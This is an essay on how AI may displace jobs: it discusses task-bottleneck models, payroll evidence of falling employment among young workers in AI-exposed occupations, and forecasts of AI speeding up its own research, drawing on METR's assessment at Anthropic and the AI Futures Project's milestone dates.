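A bottleneck limits what a firm gains from AI, but it can benefit the person who works there. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring process, the value of the product is the quality of every task multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others.

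Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this theory to AI. Suppose a worker divides *h* hours equally between *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours it gets. Output is then (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If AI takes over *k* tasks at quality θ, the worker has the same hours for fewer tasks, and output becomes

θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a paralegal splits her time equally among seven tasks and hands two to AI. She then has 40% more time for each of the other five. If the qualities of the tasks multiply to determine output, and the AI does its two tasks as well as she did, output rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or 5.4. Output still rises if the AI is much worse than she was, as long as its quality is at least 43% of hers. Her pay can also rise, because her remaining tasks are now worth more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure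 overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

This result is believable in direction but not in size, because the model assumes that 40% more time makes every task 40% better. A court filing, for example, can't get much better once it is good enough for the court to accept. Extra time is worth more to someone whose remaining tasks are open-ended. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a response to Amodei's remark in May about automating 90% of a job, gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time on routine documents and more on understanding the client and testing a strategy. A paralegal left with filing and deadlines would benefit much less.

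Pay can also rise for the workers who stay while their number falls. In the O-ring model, each worker keeps all their remaining tasks, but a firm can combine what is left of four jobs into two. How easily it can do so depends partly on where the remaining tasks fall in the sequence of work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI tends to take over chains of neighbouring steps, and that it is used less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. For example, an agent can look up the law, draft a memo and check the citations in one run. But if somebody has to phone a witness halfway through, the agent has to wait until a person has picked up the work and handed it back.

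Jobs with few tasks have the least protection from automation. In an example from aleximas, automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm pays the $10 million and keeps paying the wage. If that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole wage, so it has a much stronger reason to invest. By this argument, the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks may be at more risk than management consultants, although consultants score far higher on exposure to AI.

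### When the protection ends

The remaining tasks protect a job only while people still have to do them. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, showed that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work on the other steps rises, but when machines take over every step, demand for human work falls. The next table shows how sharp this change can be, assuming that AI's part of the work is free, customers get the whole saving and labour is the only cost. Employment starts at 100.

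| Share of the work automated | Employment if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 | Employment if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 141 |
| 90% | 32 | 316 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, an occupation grows until just before it disappears. One reader of the aleximas post summarized what the O-ring model implies for white-collar workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". In a real market, demand would stop responding to lower prices before the 99% row, since people only need so many contracts. But the 50% row is quite plausible, and a worker in that position would have good reason to think AI was good for the occupation.

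A task can also become unnecessary without being automated. If courts held all their hearings by video, nobody would need to carry exhibits into the courtroom.

Full automation may be a long way off for many tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often cheapest even in the long run, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. For example, a firm would use AI for routine contracts and pay people to handle the unusual ones. The argument is convincing at any given price for AI, but the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, and as it falls, firms have reason to automate more.

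### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees up to June 2026 at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

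Nearly half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, so counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI would miss most of an effect like this. Those counts can also overstate AI's role, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

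Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment can fall among young workers in exposed occupations without a widespread loss because the group is small. In a closely related sample from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022, and the two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 66% of all jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, an 11% fall among those in exposed jobs would equal about 0.5% of all employment.

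The pattern seems to fit the task model. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker. Employment has fallen for young people in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and risen for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Base pay has hardly changed, so the adjustment so far has been in the number of jobs.

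The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and the hiring freeze at technology firms after their pandemic boom could have produced some of this. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. The gap also kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

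Education is a more serious rival explanation, because the gap shrinks after controlling for it. If employers wanted fewer graduates for some unrelated reason, exposed occupations would do worse even without AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

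The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is larger in the sample than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they accounted for overall changes in each firm's hiring. They present the results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

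AI is also unlikely to have automated much work by the start of 2023, when young workers' employment began to fall behind. The models available then could do very little office work to a professional standard, and even GPT-4o, released in 2024, would have slowed people down on GDPval's tasks. Some firms may have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to improve. The widening of the gap since 2025 fits the models' abilities better.

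### Studies that disagree

If AI is causing employment to fall, the firms that use it most should show the largest declines, but studies that compare firms have produced conflicting results. The Stanford lab's review cites a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

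Even this test has flaws. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in other ways, such as being quicker to cut costs. A firm may also stop hiring juniors a year before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer of them. And if an adopter wins business from a rival that doesn't use AI, the jobs disappear at the rival, so the comparison makes AI look good for employment.

Remote work is the other main possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that juniors made up a smaller share of hires in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the drop. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners who will have no colleagues sitting beside them. Lambert and Schindler's result conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that the gap remains after controlling for remote work. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because work that people can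 do at home on a computer is usually also work that AI can do.

Studies of total employment mostly find no job losses from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and employment in the main US household survey, and Johnston and Makridis found that exposed sectors had gained jobs, in data that end in 2024. But Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of those trends may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK.

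Together, the studies make it likely that young people in exposed occupations have faced a worse job market since 2022, and fairly likely that AI is part of the reason. They don't support an estimate of how much AI contributed.

### Why this leaves the forecast open

The small effects so far are weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast than they appear. Few firms had deployed agents by 2025, so most of the employment data come from an economy where people used chatbots. Under the bottleneck argument, effects would also stay small for as long as people still do important tasks, whether AI takes over the last of those tasks in 2029 or never. The payroll data for experienced workers are roughly what someone would have forecast whether they expected sudden displacement or none.

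Broader economic data have the same limitation. The Stanford lab tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the US economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence, and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was rising long before generative AI. Productivity growth shows no break from its earlier trend, although it ought to change if AI were replacing labour on a large scale.

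Rising test scores are equally weak evidence for the forecast. A score covers only the tasks in the test, while the number of jobs depends on the tasks left for people, the price customers pay and how much more they buy. When a model goes from doing 80% of the work in a job to 90%, the share left for people halves, so each person can produce twice as much. Anywhere from none to half of them may then lose their jobs, depending on how much demand grows.

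The next improvement in AI will therefore affect occupations with the same score differently. In the Stanford data, employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and young customer service workers. A company's customers don't ask for twice as much help because help has become cheaper, and a representative who mostly answers routine questions has few other tasks to do. But demand for software could grow a great deal as it gets cheaper, so a better coding model might eventually bring back some of the developers' jobs.

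## How automating AI research changes the forecasts

Forecasts of lost jobs move much earlier if AI takes over the research that makes AI better. A weakness such as poor judgement, which might take people ten years to fix, could then disappear in one or two. This is usually called self-improvement, but people use the word for four different things:

1. AI makes researchers faster.
2. AI makes overall progress in AI faster.
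3. AI does all the research without people.
4. Progress feeds on itself, so that each advance comes sooner than the one before.

A forecaster can be right about any of these and still be wrong about the next.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines what it means for AI to speed up researchers. AI makes a company's staff four times as fast if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools and instead have everyone do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

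The amount of code people write is a poor substitute for this measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

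Making researchers much more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and also makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Because researchers improve the algorithms but don't make the chips, their productivity gains speed up only part of this growth.

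If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumed that experiments and labour are about equally important, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple the speed of algorithmic progress.

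| Researchers' speed | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |

A forecaster who correctly predicted researchers four times as fast, and expected progress to quadruple as well, would be badly wrong about progress.

Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. She thinks the figure at Anthropic may now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra also assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. If so, AI research resembles the occupations in which employment grows while AI does most of the work, because AI companies want far more research than they can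 get.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

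METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. For the public part of the estimate, METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

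| Calculation | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

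METR is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. One such factor could be the switch to models that reason before answering. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, but found no acceleration on a fourth. METR's earlier period starts before the first reasoning models came out, so the switch may explain part of the contrast with the later period.

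Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is believable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

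Anthropic's public statements may have somewhat understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up this work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

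Bot Mutiny reports that METR found models cannot yet make major advances by themselves in the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff had no use for suggest that poor judgement is part of the reason. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

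### When does progress accelerate by itself?

Suppose AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Every time software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. The next improvement would also be harder to find, and whether progress accelerated would depend on which effect was stronger. A simple model writes this as

*A* = *R*^*r*

where *A* is the efficiency of the software, *R* is all the research done so far, and *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when *R* doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

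If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research than the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are doing that research, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long (1.41/2). If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
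|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 48 months |
| All four | 15 months | 7.5 years |

Knowing the exact day on which AI takes over all the research isn't enough to determine which column describes the world, because the same day is consistent with both. The middle column can't continue forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. Something outside the model, such as a physical limit on efficiency, would have to end it.

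The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important, as Cotra assumes, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only 41%. Efficiency would then double every six months if *r* were 2, and progress would accelerate only if *r* were higher.

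A stricter version of the objection holds that no amount of labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiments is 0.5 and each accounts for half of costs, unlimited free researchers would only double the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, overall progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast.

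Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out strong versions like this one. The pace of progress there roughly doubled, mostly through more labour, while computing power grew no faster than before. This is a good reply if METR's central estimate is right, but a true speed-up of 1.3 would be within the limit. Davidson also accepts that a shortage of experiments could become a problem later. Some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, and no number of AI researchers could discover those on a fixed set of chips.

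Better software may also ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If new algorithms halve that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for *r* returns to 1. This works only as long as small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make acceleration more likely, but he still thinks it "could go either way". The evidence moved him much further towards expecting full automation soon. Even if progress never accelerates by itself, he expects full automation of the research to make progress two to three times as fast. That speedup alone could move the missing abilities several years earlier in a forecast of jobs in 2030.

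### The AI Futures Project's milestones and dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, has published some of the earliest dates for automated research. It uses three main milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
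| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An Automated Coder would not necessarily put any programmers out of work. The definition compares losing the AI with losing the human programmers, but a company could keep both. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses "parity" for the point at which losing the AI becomes the worse loss. Suppose a company's output is 100 with people and AI together, 20 with AI alone and 10 with people alone. It has passed parity, but laying off everyone would still reduce its output by 80%.

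Cotra's other two milestones come before and after parity. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress at all without people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, so employers have no reason to keep anyone. In April, Cotra thought AI research had probably not even reached adequacy, because a company staffed only by agents would get stuck within weeks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explained a simple way to get such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times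 normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August, giving a date of about May 2028.

METR's assessment then led forecasters to expect the later milestones sooner. Five days after it was published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50% that month. All of them now expect one in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

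Several methods gave similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

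The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company or on METR's interpretation of those data. If the index exaggerates Anthropic's recent progress, that error makes several of the dates too early. The last method also uses a model that had just assigned a probability of less than 1 in 25 to what actually happened. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also matched a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

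These dates are far from 2050, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel answered before METR's assessment came out and considered a somewhat different milestone, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of two decades. Much of the gap probably comes from how strongly each group expects AI to speed up its own development.

### Two routes to displacement

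On the research-first route, AI companies automate their own research before AI can do most other jobs. The automated researchers could then work on abilities that AI still lacks, such as learning on the job, which they might solve within months. A law firm might notice little change until a system arrived that could do nearly all of a paralegal's remote work. Tests on office tasks would give little warning, since the abilities they measure could all improve at once.

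In a 2025 Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, and that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy. They also argue that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, so by the time AI could do all of it, AI would already be able to do many other jobs.

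Progress can also speed itself up on this route, but more slowly. Companies earn money from AI that does ordinary work, then spend it on more chips. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar loop in which AI must also automate the physical parts of its own production, including chip factories and power plants. Cotra calls this a "slow" takeoff, though it would still transform the world within years. In the fast version, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months of full automation, and physical technology hardly changes until afterwards.

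METR's findings are evidence against the order that Erdil and Barnett expected, because AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic a great deal while its measured effects on total employment remain small. But AI research may be unusually easy to speed up, because much of it is code and the people who do it know the models especially well. Erdil and Barnett could also still be right that broad automation matters more, since a twofold speed-up at Anthropic affects a paralegal's job only once a law firm uses the resulting model.

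The two routes call for different things to watch:

| What to watch | If research comes first | If broad automation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing good experiments | The most important ability | One specialist skill among many |
| Learning on the job | Could arrive late and suddenly | Needed early, in most jobs |
| Using ordinary office software | Matters little at first | Needed early |
| Computing power | Enough for experiments | Enough to run many millions of agents |
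| Robots | Could lag far behind software | Needed for a large part of the economy |
| Best early sign | Faster progress without faster growth in chips or staff | Firms in many industries delegating whole tasks |

Faster AI research would not by itself provide everything else needed to displace workers. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrived at the end of 2027, Amodei's forecast would have 29 months left. Better robot designs might come quickly in that time, but factories would still have to build tens of millions of robots to replace most people in physical jobs. A more capable model also wouldn't change who has to sign a court filing, and a regulator might be more cautious about a system that nobody fully understands.

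Employers might not be able to buy the model at all. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies already have internal models more powerful than those they sell. If AI research is automated first, developers would also have more reason to keep their chips for research, so AI labour could become scarcer for law firms just as it became good enough to replace their staff.

These limits are weakest for remote office work. A sufficiently capable system would be a drop-in remote worker, which would remove much of the preparation that slows adoption now. New firms could also use it from the start and undercut established ones. So if the AI Futures Project's dates are right and developers sell such a system, heavy losses of entry-level office jobs by 2030 become much more plausible, while most nurses and electricians would still have jobs.
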